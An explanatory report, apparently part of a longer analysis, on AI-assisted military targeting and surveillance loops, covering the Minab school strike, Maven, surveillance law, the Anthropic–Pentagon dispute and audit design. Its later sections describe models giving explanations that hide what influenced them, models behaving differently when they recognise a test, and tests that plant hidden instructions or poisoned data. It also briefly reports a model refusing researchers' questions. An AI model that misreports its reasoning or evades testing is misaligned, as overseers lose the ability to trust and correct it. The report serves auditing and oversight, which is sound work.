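2. In 2019, an analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a system that wasn't connected to the main database.
3. Before the war, the site went into Maven along with other potential targets and emerged as a recommended target for the first day.
4. Some staff at US Central Command, which ran the operation, expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. The reason for this expectation is unclear.
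5. Nobody from the military's civilian harm teams reviewed the site. The Pentagon had cut Central Command's team from ten people to one, and planners had not involved the group.
6. Officers generated the strike coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

Reports about the imagery seem inconsistent. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a New York Times finding that targeting officials used satellite images about seven years old that did not show the school. But an image from 2019 should have shown the wall and the playground. The image may have been older or less detailed than reported, or nobody may have checked it for signs of a school.

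AI's part in the error is disputed. The officials in Bloomberg's account blamed excessive reliance on Maven, among other causes. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the quality of the data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had caused the error. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that officials had told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to be the cause, and had attributed the mistake to human error. The same article says, based on a preliminary assessment by Central Command, that the school had gone onto an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision.

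These accounts are largely compatible. If the database listed the building as a military facility, Maven could have ranked it as a good target without malfunctioning. It's less clear whether recognition software also made a mistake. Craig Jones, a researcher at Newcastle University, said in March that AI might have identified the school as a military target. The later accounts attribute the error to the database and don't report a failure of image recognition, but only the unpublished investigation could settle this.

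If Bloomberg's account is right, Palantir considered it the government's job to check the age of the data, while some of the government's staff expected the software to do it. Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies. An automatic check therefore looks feasible, but this doesn't prove that it would have caught this error.

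Multiple reviewers gave less protection than they might seem to. If five people review a target and each has an independent 50% chance of noticing that the building is a school, the chance that all five miss it is about 3%. But if all five read the same outdated entry and nobody opens a new image, they will probably all miss it. The strike level in the table therefore requires independent evidence, however many people sign.

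A basic check would also have been feasible. Checking a recent image of each of the 1,000 targets for five minutes would have taken about 83 hours, or roughly one working day for ten people, which is how many Central Command's civilian harm team used to have. Its one remaining member would have needed more than ten working days. However, a proper assessment takes longer than five minutes, and the Los Angeles Times notes that it's unclear whether the team's checks would have raised doubts about the site.

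Since the school was a fixed building, analysts could have checked it at any time in the years before the war. The order for a massive opening attack created the pressure by shortening the time for finalising the target list. Crootof blames this kind of process. She notes that misidentification led to deadly US strikes in Afghanistan in 2015 and 2021, and argues that AI can make such mistakes happen faster and more often. In her view, blaming the technology for Minab would distract from the Pentagon's decision to scrap the practices meant to prevent such strikes.

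The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran issued the latest official findings in September 2026. It concluded that the US had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target, and that the failure went beyond negligence. It also found reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that a White House spokeswoman dismissed the finding and said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

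The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that officials intended to delay the Pentagon's report, although people involved had described it as all but complete for months. A defence bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the final report to a committee within 30 days of completion, but this may not speed up delivery much because the Pentagon still describes the investigation as ongoing.

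### Whether AI support reduces civilian harm

There are good reasons to hope that AI could reduce civilian harm. Crootof cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents which found that misidentification was behind half of all cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan. Software that recognised more schools and mistook fewer civilians for fighters could prevent some of these. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* reports that some people see AI as a way to reduce civilian casualties, while others argue that it can't replace professional judgement. A Palantir spokesperson called the company's technology critical to protecting civilians in war. But the public claims about Maven's performance mostly concern speed and scale, which don't show whether it selects the right targets.

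Identifying the people in a vehicle can be harder than detecting the vehicle. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed during the 2019 US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. The ground commander then called in an attack. A survivor, Barakat, later told the US broadcaster NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work. He lost an arm, and both friends died. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. If his account is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but that was no evidence that the people inside were fighters.

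*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), published in November, accompanies the Airwars analysis of Somalia. It compares alleged US strikes in the two years before and after December 2017, when Maven arrived at a base in Somalia used by US special forces. The sources for Airwars' database include US military statements, local and international news, photographs, videos, social media posts and documents obtained under freedom of information law (The Intercept, 2020).

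The figures, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), are as follows:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Deaths rose mostly because there were more strikes. Deaths per strike also rose, from 0.39 before Maven to 0.52 afterwards. At the earlier rate, the 153 strikes after Maven would have caused about 60 deaths instead of 79, so the higher rate accounts for about 19 deaths.

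The increase in the share of strikes that harmed civilians could also be due to chance. If the share rose from about 9 of 64 strikes to about 31 of 153, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large roughly a quarter of the time.

Other changes could explain the whole increase without Maven. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which relaxed a rule requiring near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The Intercept (2025) reports that attacks in Somalia tripled after Trump relaxed the targeting rules in his first term.

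The death counts are also uncertain. For the entire US campaign since 2007, Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* lists 244 to 407 alleged civilian deaths and considers 91 to 167 of them confirmed or adequately supported. The US military has confirmed five. A change in local reporting after 2017 could also have affected the comparison.

The analysis therefore doesn't show that Maven caused more deaths, and Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed. Its narrower conclusion, that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm in Somalia, is reasonable. But these figures can't rule out a benefit, because looser rules might have hidden it.

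A better comparison would need to separate the strikes that used Maven from those that didn't, but the military may be unable to do this even for a single strike. In February 2024, a US strike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, on a night when US forces attacked more than 85 targets. Central Command's chief technology officer said that month that Maven had helped to identify those targets. When Airwars asked about al-Rawi's death, a spokesperson first replied that there was no indication that AI was used in the targeting, then said that the command had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes the officer had described.

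## Legal authority when a machine chooses what to observe

An officer can approve a request only if some law allows the observation. Surveillance law usually requires people to decide the purpose, target or method before collection starts. For example, a judge approves a wiretap on a particular phone. In a closed loop, people approve the purpose in advance, but the software picks many of the targets later, based on what it finds.

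Suppose a US intelligence agency is searching for a foreign freighter off the American coast. The system detects a small boat leaving the freighter, photographs a marina where the boat may have gone, and identifies the boat's owner. Nobody had that marina or person in mind when they approved the search. Whether this is lawful depends on who must authorise the search, whether each new image or lookup counts as a new collection, and whether the agency needs separate permission to analyse data it already holds.

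### Executive Order 12333 and images of domestic areas

Much US intelligence collection abroad rests on Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981. The order doesn't require a court to approve each target, but agencies may collect information about "US persons" (citizens, permanent residents and most American organisations) only under procedures the Attorney General has approved. Within the United States, or against US persons abroad, agencies must use the least intrusive technique feasible. If a technique would require a warrant in a police investigation, the Attorney General must also find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

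The Defense Department's Manual 5240.01 (2016) contains the procedures for the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, including the NRO and NGA. Under the manual, information counts as collected when an agency receives it, whether or not the agency keeps it. The 1982 rules counted electronic data as collected only after processing had made it intelligible, so an agency could have argued that it hadn't collected an unprocessed image.

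The manual makes an exception for information that only momentarily passes through a computer system. This arguably covers a satellite that analyses an image on board and then deletes it. If so, the satellite could use the image to choose its next target without having collected anything in the legal sense.

The manual also excludes overhead imagery and information about vessels from its definition of US person information, unless something links them to a specific US person. A photograph of an unidentified boat at its berth falls under the definition only once a US owner's name is attached. An analyst who makes that link can recognise that different rules now apply. An automated loop can make it in under a second, so its developers have to ensure that the loop stops when it does.

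The manual also presumes that a person outside the United States, or whose location is unknown, is not a US person, and that a person inside the country is one. Software that follows a boat from the open sea into a US marina should therefore start treating the people aboard as US persons by default.

Separate rules apply to domestic imagery, which US military instructions define as satellite or aerial imagery of US land and of the sea up to 12 nautical miles offshore. An organisation that wants such imagery normally needs a "proper use memorandum", in which an official states each year what imagery the organisation needs, how it will use the images, and that it understands the legal restrictions. Like a standing order, the memorandum approves a purpose, and the individual images are chosen later. However, an official who writes a memorandum for flood mapping or pilot training is unlikely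 to have foreseen a search for a freighter's visitors.

The executive order lets agencies keep information from overhead reconnaissance that is "not directed at specific United States persons". The word "directed" implies that someone has a target in mind. If software photographs a whole harbour to look for an unidentified boat, the image probably isn't directed at anyone in particular. If it photographs one berth every day because of who owns the boat there, the images are directed at the owner on any sensible reading, even if no employee chose the berth.

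In 2007 the Department of Homeland Security planned an office to give civil and law enforcement agencies more access to spy satellites for domestic use. Members of Congress objected on privacy grounds, and the department dropped the plan in 2009.

### Section 702 and what counts as a query

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) covers communications, not photographs, but it could apply to a loop that fuses sources if the loop searches intercepted messages for a boat's owner. Under Section 702, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves procedures for choosing targets, handling their messages and searching them. Intelligence agencies then choose the targets, who must be foreigners abroad, and American communications companies have to hand over the messages. The official estimate for 2025 was 349,823 targets, according to *The restoration of FISA Section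 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). This kind of approval suits a loop much better than individual warrants do, because the court checks the rules for choosing targets rather than each choice.

The law behind this programme has lapsed, but collection continues. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that Section 702 ended automatically on 12 June 2026, but existing court orders remain valid until they expire. In March, the court reportedly approved the programme for a year, so collection can continue until about 17 March 2027. After that, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target, supported by sworn facts and probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. A system that selected new targets every few minutes couldn't operate under that procedure.

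Congress has not agreed on a replacement. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that the House voted 235–191 in April to renew the law until 2029, but the Senate voted 47–52 in June against taking up the bill. Some lawmakers want to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill, but as of 18 November, negotiators had not decided whether to include it.

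Much of the argument is about searching messages that agencies already hold. When a foreign target writes to an American, the agency collects the American's side of the conversation too, and an analyst can later look for it with a "US-person query". The FBI's own count of these queries fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. For comparison, a loop that looked up an owner for each of the 110 daily alerts in the earlier example would run about 40,000 searches a year. (Only searches for Americans would count as US-person queries.)

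The FBI's query count depends on what its staff record as a query. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026), an FBI tool gave users a menu of people in contact with a foreign target and let them pick one and review that person's communications. The Justice Department found that each selection was a new query of the raw data, although the tool appeared only to sort earlier results. The FBI switched the tool off, but it lacked the records to establish whether the queries had followed the rules.

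The New York Times reported that the court went further in its ruling of 17 March 2026. According to the Times, the court ruled that when an agency searches for a foreigner and then filters the results to one American's messages, the search becomes a US-person query, and that the agencies must redesign their filters. Nextgov/FCW couldn't independently confirm this. The opinion is classified, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) is suing for its release.

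If the report is right, the ruling matters for any loop that uses these messages. Software that filters and ranks data until only one American's records remain has in effect searched for that person, even if nobody typed a name. It would have to detect this, apply the stricter rules and log the query. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, FBI Director Kash Patel has said that over 99% of the bureau's queries comply with the rules. But that figure can't include searches that software never recorded as queries.

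In *United States v. Hasbajrami*, a federal district court in New York held that the government needs a warrant to search Section 702 data for a US person, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement*. The agency had collected the messages lawfully, but the court treated the later search as a separate matter under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and intelligence agencies have long argued that a warrant requirement would slow urgent investigations.

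### The US national-security AI rules

The main policy on AI in US national security is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June. It replaced President Biden's memorandum NSM-25, whose accompanying framework prohibited some uses of AI and required risk assessments and human oversight for others that could seriously affect people's rights or safety.

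The new memorandum puts more emphasis on adopting AI quickly. MeriTalk's *White House Orders AI Push Across National Security Agencies* reports that it gave officials 90 days to write policy on governing AI in national security systems, and gave the defence secretary 90 days to update the directive on autonomous weapons. Both deadlines fell in early September. The practical limits on a loop will depend more on these policies than on the memorandum.

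The White House promised that agencies would never use AI to "conduct unlawful surveillance against the American people". This promise leaves existing law to set the limits, so it doesn't prevent an agency from buying a person's location history and analysing it automatically if the law allows that. EPIC, which opposes the memorandum, similarly argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that agencies get little information on how to protect constitutional rights and privacy in practice.

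### European safeguards at each stage

In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights ruled on a British system of bulk interception, in which an agency intercepts large flows of messages and searches them afterwards. The court divided the process into four stages: intercepting and initially storing the data, applying search terms, examining the results, and keeping, using or sharing them. It held that the intrusion on privacy increases with each stage, so a government has to assess necessity and proportionality at every stage. An independent body has to authorise the operation at the outset, another has to supervise it, and there has to be an independent review afterwards.

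The British system failed on three points. A minister, rather than an independent body, approved the warrants. Warrant applications didn't list the categories of search terms. Analysts could use terms linked to an identifiable person, such as an email address, without prior internal approval.

A loop could meet similar requirements if an independent body approved the mission and the types of follow-up, and a person approved any follow-up that concerned someone identifiable. The case was about private communications, so applying it to satellite images is an inference. A photograph of a ship usually reveals less than a private message, so a court might accept weaker safeguards for it.

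In February 2023, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that automated analysis of data the police already hold lawfully intrudes on privacy in its own right, because it can produce knowledge about a person that no single file contains. The case concerned laws in Hesse and Hamburg that let police combine and analyse stored data automatically. Hesse used a platform based on software from Palantir, the company that makes Maven.

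The seriousness of the intrusion depends on the data and the method. The court considered how much data the police could use, how sensitive it was, how they had obtained it, and how many people in it had given no reason for suspicion. A simple search for a known suspect is less intrusive than an open search for patterns or a program that rates how dangerous people are. The court was especially wary of self-learning systems because people may be unable to follow how such a system reached a result.

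Police may use a highly intrusive analysis only to protect especially important interests, such as life or liberty, against a sufficiently specific danger. A legislature can set a lower threshold if it restricts the data and methods enough. The provisions in Hesse and Hamburg allowed analysis to prevent future crimes even without such a danger and put almost no limits on the data or methods, so the court found them unconstitutional.

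Under this reasoning, developers can make a loop less intrusive by limiting its data and methods. A program that compares the length of one freighter with ships in port uses little data and a narrow method, while one that searches harbour records, phone locations and purchases for "unusual" boat owners uses far more data and a much broader method, even if both order the same final photograph. The ruling was about police, so it doesn't automatically set the same thresholds for foreign intelligence, but it is the clearest statement among these regimes that analysis can require its own legal basis.

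The Netherlands has tried to combine prior approval with supervision during an operation. Under the Dutch intelligence act of 2017, a minister approves the use of intrusive powers such as hacking and bulk interception. An independent board, the TIB, then reviews the approval, and the intelligence services can't go ahead if the board finds it unlawful. A second body, the CTIVD, supervises how the services use these powers. The act also forbids the services from taking measures against a person solely on the basis of automated data analysis.

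Prior approval was hard to apply to targets that changed quickly, such as hackers who moved between servers. Since July 2024, a temporary law on countries with offensive cyber programmes has allowed the services to add some newly discovered systems to an already approved operation. In exchange, the CTIVD gained the power to stop unlawful activity in progress. This is probably the closest existing model for a loop, because it allows follow-up targets within an approved operation. However, it requires a supervisor who can keep up with the additions, and a machine can add systems much faster than a team of hackers can.

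The EU AI Act adds few obligations for intelligence agencies because it excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a company operates them. The exclusion therefore ends if harbour police start using the same system for ordinary law enforcement. The system could then count as high-risk if it profiles people in criminal investigations, which would bring duties such as risk management, logging and human oversight.

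### Purchased data and commercial satellites

An agency may be able to buy information that it would otherwise need a court order to obtain. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a person's phone location history from a phone company. The Defense Intelligence Agency had bought location data from phones worldwide, including in the United States. It told Senator Ron Wyden in a 2021 memo that it didn't think *Carpenter* required a warrant for commercially available data.

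Under its own policy, the DIA kept the American data in a separate database that staff could search only with special permission, which it had granted five times in two and a half years. This is a sensible design for a loop, because the system can't search the domestic data while following a lead. But the agency could change the policy without asking a court.

Supporters of buying data argue that an intelligence agency shouldn't be barred from information that any advertiser can buy. Critics reply that an advertiser can't arrest anyone and usually has no intercepted messages to combine with the data. In November 2026, more than two dozen advocacy groups asked Congress to close this "data broker loophole". In a letter quoted in Common Dreams' *Coalition Says Don't Renew Spying Power in NDAA*, they argued that AI is making it cheaper and easier to compile and analyse Americans' data at scale.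 A loop strengthens their argument because it can buy data about a person as soon as one of its detections points to them, without waiting for an analyst to take an interest.

The domestic imagery rules can apply to images bought from commercial satellites, since the definition covers those satellites too. In practice, the rules for commercial images have been looser. An older Air Force instruction let intelligence units use commercial images of domestic areas for purposes such as training without higher-level approval, as long as they recorded the reason and who had approved it. The rules don't apply to private companies, which can order a sharp image of a marina from a service such as SkyFi.

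US courts have given only partial guidance on when police need a warrant to observe from above. In *Dow Chemical v. United States* (1986), the Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency could photograph a chemical plant from an aircraft without a warrant. It suggested that a warrant might be required for sophisticated equipment that isn't generally available to the public, such as satellite technology. The public can now buy satellite images, so that distinction offers less protection than it did in 1986.

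The number of images may matter more legally than their sharpness. Baltimore's police once used aircraft that photographed about 32 square miles of the city every second during daylight. People appeared only as dots, but analysts could follow a dot from a crime scene and use other data to identify the person. In *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021), a federal appeals court held by 8 votes to 7 that accessing these records was a search and that the programme, which ran without warrants, was unconstitutional.

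A satellite that takes a few images of a marina each day provides a far less continuous record than the Baltimore aircraft, which took one image every second. The ruling therefore has little bearing on occasional satellite photographs, but it becomes more relevant if a loop fills the gaps between them with purchased phone locations.

### Limits set by suppliers

A supplier can restrict a loop even where the law doesn't, through its contract or the way its software behaves. The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, whose language model Claude provided part of the reasoning in Maven, tests how far such restrictions can go.

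Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute from the appeal court's opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still banned the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the Pentagon to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept such a term, and it refused on 26 February. In March he designated the company a supply chain risk, and the Pentagon ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

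The Pentagon argued that it couldn't rely on a model that might refuse to cooperate during an operation, because a refusal could get people killed. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes two pieces of the Pentagon's evidence: Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had claimed that a potential operation would violate its terms. Another argument for the Pentagon's position is that elected officials and courts should set the limits on military power, rather than a company that voters can't remove.

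Anthropic argued that it had shown no hostility and that the government was punishing it for its contract terms and public statements. In its latest petition, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company also complained that Hegseth had skipped the notice and opportunity to respond that Congress required. The case for the surveillance ban is that "any lawful use" permits a great deal when agencies can buy data without a warrant. Congress wrote many of the existing rules when analysis required human analysts, which limited how many people an agency could follow.

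Two courts reached different results under different laws. Hegseth had relied on two statutes. On 27 August, a federal court in California ruled against him on the first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" might compromise a system. The court also found that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

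On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on the second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that this law covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a system, so the majority didn't require hostile intent. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the government version of Claude after delivery, but the majority thought that training the model and being able to supply updates were enough. It accepted that the Pentagon had not followed the required procedure beforehand, but considered the error harmless. The dissenting judge would have required malicious intent under this law too.

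As a result, one designation is blocked and the other remains in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, as *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports. Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, citing three earlier cases in which it had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

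Whoever wins, a supplier's terms are a weak safeguard for a loop. The customer can switch to a supplier with looser terms, and NSPM-11 directs agencies to make it easier to bring in models from several companies. The terms can also be hard to apply. Looking up one boat owner isn't mass surveillance, but looking up an owner after every alert could gradually become it, and the model may process each request without any record of the others. A ban on autonomous weapons wouldn't cover the marina search, because the system only directs a camera.

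### The freighter and the marina

The agency's search for the freighter is easier to judge one step at a time. Suppose its standing order authorises a search for the ship off the coast but doesn't mention marinas or private boats. This is how the US rules would probably apply:

| Step | What changes | What the agency needs |
|---|---|---|
| Radar finds the freighter 40 nautical miles out, with a 12 m boat alongside | Nothing: a foreign ship on the open sea | The existing order |
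| The system photographs a marina | The image is domestic | A proper use memorandum that covers this purpose |
| Software matches the boat to one at a berth | It is still a boat without a name | Nothing more |
| An AIS signal and a ship register give the owner, a US citizen | The record now identifies a US person | A permitted ground, such as foreign intelligence |
| The system orders daily images of the berth | The collection is directed at the owner | A ground for targeting this person, and possibly the Attorney General's approval |
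| It searches Section 702 messages for the owner's name | This is a US-person query | A reason to expect foreign intelligence, and a warrant if the court follows *Hasbajrami* |

The loop should stop at least twice. It should stop before it takes the image of the marina, because the order for the freighter doesn't authorise domestic imagery. Software can easily enforce this with a map of the 12-mile line. It should stop again before it looks up the owner, because once the name appears in a record, the agency has already obtained information about a US person. An officer who reviews the record can then only decide whether to keep and use it.

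The officer also needs to know how likely the name is to be right. If matches like this one are correct 80% of the time and the register is up to date for 90% of boats, the name is correct about 72% of the time, assuming the two errors are independent. More than one search in four would then target someone with no connection to the boat. Even when the name is right, the owner may have lent the boat to someone else that day.

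A loop may also fail to meet the duty to use the least intrusive feasible technique, because it compares only the sensors on its list, and the least intrusive option may not be a sensor. The coastguard could stop the boat at sea or ask the harbourmaster who came in that afternoon. A system that can only order images and search databases can't suggest either option, so the officer has to consider them.

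In Europe, the approvals would come at slightly different points. The reasoning in *Big Brother Watch*, applied here, would require independent approval of the original search and internal approval before the system used the owner's name as a search term. Under the German reasoning, the agency would need a legal basis for combining the image, the AIS signal and the register, even if it held all three lawfully. The Dutch temporary law might be a model for adding the boat to the operation while a supervisor watched, but it doesn't cover this kind of search.

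The result in the United States would also change if the owner turned out to be a Norwegian visitor. The marina would still be domestic, but most of the protections for US persons would no longer apply, and the proposed warrant requirement for Section 702 searches wouldn't cover the visitor. Germany's Constitutional Court rejected a similar distinction in 2020, when it ruled that the country's foreign intelligence service must respect the fundamental rights of foreigners abroad. Allies that share a loop would therefore need to determine which country's law applies to each search, as well as who owns the boat.

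## Records, tests and audits

Anyone who later wants to judge whether the search for the boat's owner was lawful needs to know what the system had found by then, which rule it applied and who approved the search. The FBI couldn't answer such questions about its filter tool because it hadn't kept the records. A loop can make tens of thousands of decisions a year, so its developers have to make the software record each one as it happens.

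### One decision, on record

A decision record should let a stranger reconstruct why the system ordered an observation. The example below is for a photograph taken under the trawler order. The figures in both the record and the order are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Standing order | Trawler T, version 1, valid 1–15 November 2026 |
| Data | Radar image taken at 16:18 UTC on 6 November, received at 16:36: a 36 m vessel at 2.31° S, 100.27° W, with no matching AIS signal. T's last AIS message: 08:52. Cloud forecast issued at 12:00: clear |
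| Age of data when the order left | Radar 27 minutes; AIS 7 hours 53 minutes; forecast 4 hours 45 minutes |
| Software | Ship detector 4.2, photo matcher 2.1, planner 1.8. Assumed rates: the matcher reports a match in 85% of images of T and 5% of images of other vessels |
| Estimate before | The vessel is T: 0.40 |
| Options | Optical image at 17:09: 0.53 bits, $4,000 (chosen). Radar image at 23:40: 0.02 bits, $1,000. Optical image at 18:31: rejected, more than 1 hour after the detection. No image: 0 bits |
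| Rule for choosing | Most information per dollar among the permitted options |
| Automatic checks | Area, sensor, period, priority and budget passed; $3,000 of $20,000 already spent |
| Approval | Duty officer 14 received the request at 16:37, opened the radar image and approved at 16:44 |
| Order sent | 16:45: optical image at 0.5 m resolution, 20 km by 20 km, centred on the detection |
| Result | Image taken at 17:09, received at 18:02, no cloud. Match confidence 0.86, above the threshold of 0.80 |
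| Estimate after | The vessel is T: 0.92. First of two confirmed sightings |

A reviewer can check the final estimate by hand with Bayes' rule. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.40 × 0.85 = 0.34 for T and 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.03 for another vessel, so the probability that the vessel is T is 0.34/0.37 = 0.92.

The rejected options matter because a reviewer may have to decide whether a cheaper or less intrusive observation would have been enough. Here the radar image cost a quarter as much but would have revealed almost nothing about the vessel's identity. The system also needs to record refusals and the times it considered ordering an image but didn't. Without these records, a reviewer can't tell whether it ignored a place or looked and found nothing worth pursuing.

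The system should save everything up to the order before it sends the order, and add the result afterwards. Otherwise a later estimate could replace the original 0.40 and make the decision look better supported than it was. Late records are a real problem in intelligence work. CTIVD's *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026) lists, among other unlawful acts, a case in which the Dutch intelligence service AIVD passed on personal data and documented this only four years later.

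The system can make changes to its log detectable by calculating a hash of each record, a short code that changes if anyone alters the record, and including it in the next record. Somebody outside the team keeps a copy of the latest hash. To hide an edit to an old record, an employee would have to change every later record too, and the final hash would then no longer match the outside copy. This method can't reveal decisions that the system never logged.

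### Replay

A reviewer with a complete record can replay the decision by running the same software on the same data with the same settings. If the replay produces a different order, the record is missing something that affected the software's output.

Replay becomes more useful when the reviewer changes one input. Suppose many trawlers in the area resemble T, and the matcher mistakes 30% of them for T instead of 5%. The photograph's expected value would fall from 0.53 to 0.23 bits, but the planner would still choose it because the radar image's value is far lower. However, the match would raise the probability that the vessel is T to only 0.65. In that case, ordering the photograph was reasonable, but the "confirmed sighting" was much weaker evidence than the agency thought.

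Language models are harder to replay. The same model can give different answers to the same request, and a supplier may withdraw the version used for the decision. In the Anthropic dispute, the Pentagon ordered the company's products removed within 180 days, which could leave reviewers with no model to run. The system should save the model's exact input and output. A reviewer can then use the saved output to replay everything after that step. If the model is still available, the reviewer can also run it 100 times on the saved input to see how often it proposes the same order.

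Replay can't fill in observations that nobody made. If the corrected settings favour port C but the system photographed port B, there may be no image of C from that day.

### Why a model's explanation isn't proof of its reasons

A language model can also write a paragraph explaining why it proposed an image. This explanation is not a reliable record, although it is much easier to read than a table of settings. The model generates it in the same way as any other text, and it can leave out what actually influenced the proposal.

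A model's explanation of its answer can omit what influenced that answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions preceded by examples in which the correct answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often, even when it was wrong. Their explanations defended the answers on other grounds and almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, Anthropic ran a related test on models that write out their reasoning before they answer. When a hint in the question had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. Newer models may disclose such influences more often, but an auditor would need to measure that for the model in use.

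Changing the input is a better test of the model's explanation. Suppose the model writes that it proposed an image because T's AIS was silent. The reviewer reruns the request 100 times with normal AIS messages added. If the model still proposes the image in 90 runs, the silence can't have been the main reason. If it proposes the image in only five, the explanation has some support, though there may have been other reasons. The written explanation is still worth keeping because it helps the reviewer choose which inputs to change.

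### Tests before use and after each change

Replay examines decisions the system has already made. Before the system controls real satellites, testers can also run it in a simulation, where they know every ship's position and can check the system's calibration. Suppose that in 1,000 cases it gives a probability of 0.95 that a ship is at a certain port. If it is right in fewer than 930 of them, that is strong evidence of overconfidence, because a well-calibrated system would do that badly less than 1% of the time. However, developers often build their own assumptions into a simulation. If their simulated smugglers never broadcast false positions, the system can pass without being able to handle the *Skipper*.

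Testers could use past cases. For example, they could give the system the *Skipper*'s AIS messages from 2025 in the order they arrived and see whether it requests an image of the false position off Guyana. They would have to withhold everything published later, which is difficult because a language model's training data may include reports of the case. The system may also request an image that nobody took at the time. Archives from satellites that photograph everything on a fixed schedule reduce this problem.

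Testers can also plant false data. They might add an invented ship track, sell the system the same image twice under different names, or send back its own report, reworded by a partner. In the port example, the returned report should leave the probability at 0.42. If the system uses a language model, testers should also hide instructions in a document it reads, such as an order to ignore the permitted area. Congress has told the Pentagon to write a security policy for all its AI systems, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The policy must cover data poisoning, jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its limits) and unauthorised access. These tests would show whether such a policy works in a particular loop.

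Sensors also fail by accident, so the tests should include blurred images, missing AIS messages and data that arrive six hours late. Performance may drop under these conditions, but the system's confidence should drop too. If the loop still reports 95% confidence after losing half of its AIS data, either its conclusion rests on other data or its confidence calculation doesn't account for the loss.

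Finally, someone should stop the loop without warning. The team should measure how long the system keeps sending new orders, how many orders already with satellite operators it can cancel, and whether any partner's scheduler reissues the canceled ones. At the NRO constellation's rate of about 1,100 collections a day, a stop command that took an hour to reach every part of the system would allow about 46 more collections. The drill also has to include the restart, to check that orders that expired during the stop don't resume.

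Each change to a model, threshold or sensor can invalidate earlier test results. A simple first check is to replay the last 1,000 decisions with the old and new versions. If they differ on 40, people need to examine only those 40 to see which version did better. The new version can then run on live data for a while without permission to issue commands.

Advanced AI systems can recognise a test and change their outputs, as the think tank IAPS notes in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. A model might stay within the permitted area during an obvious simulation but go outside it in operation. Testers can make this less likely by planting a few unannounced cases in the normal data stream, but they can't rule it out. The limits enforced by ordinary software are therefore still necessary, however well the model does in tests.

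### Accreditation of vision models

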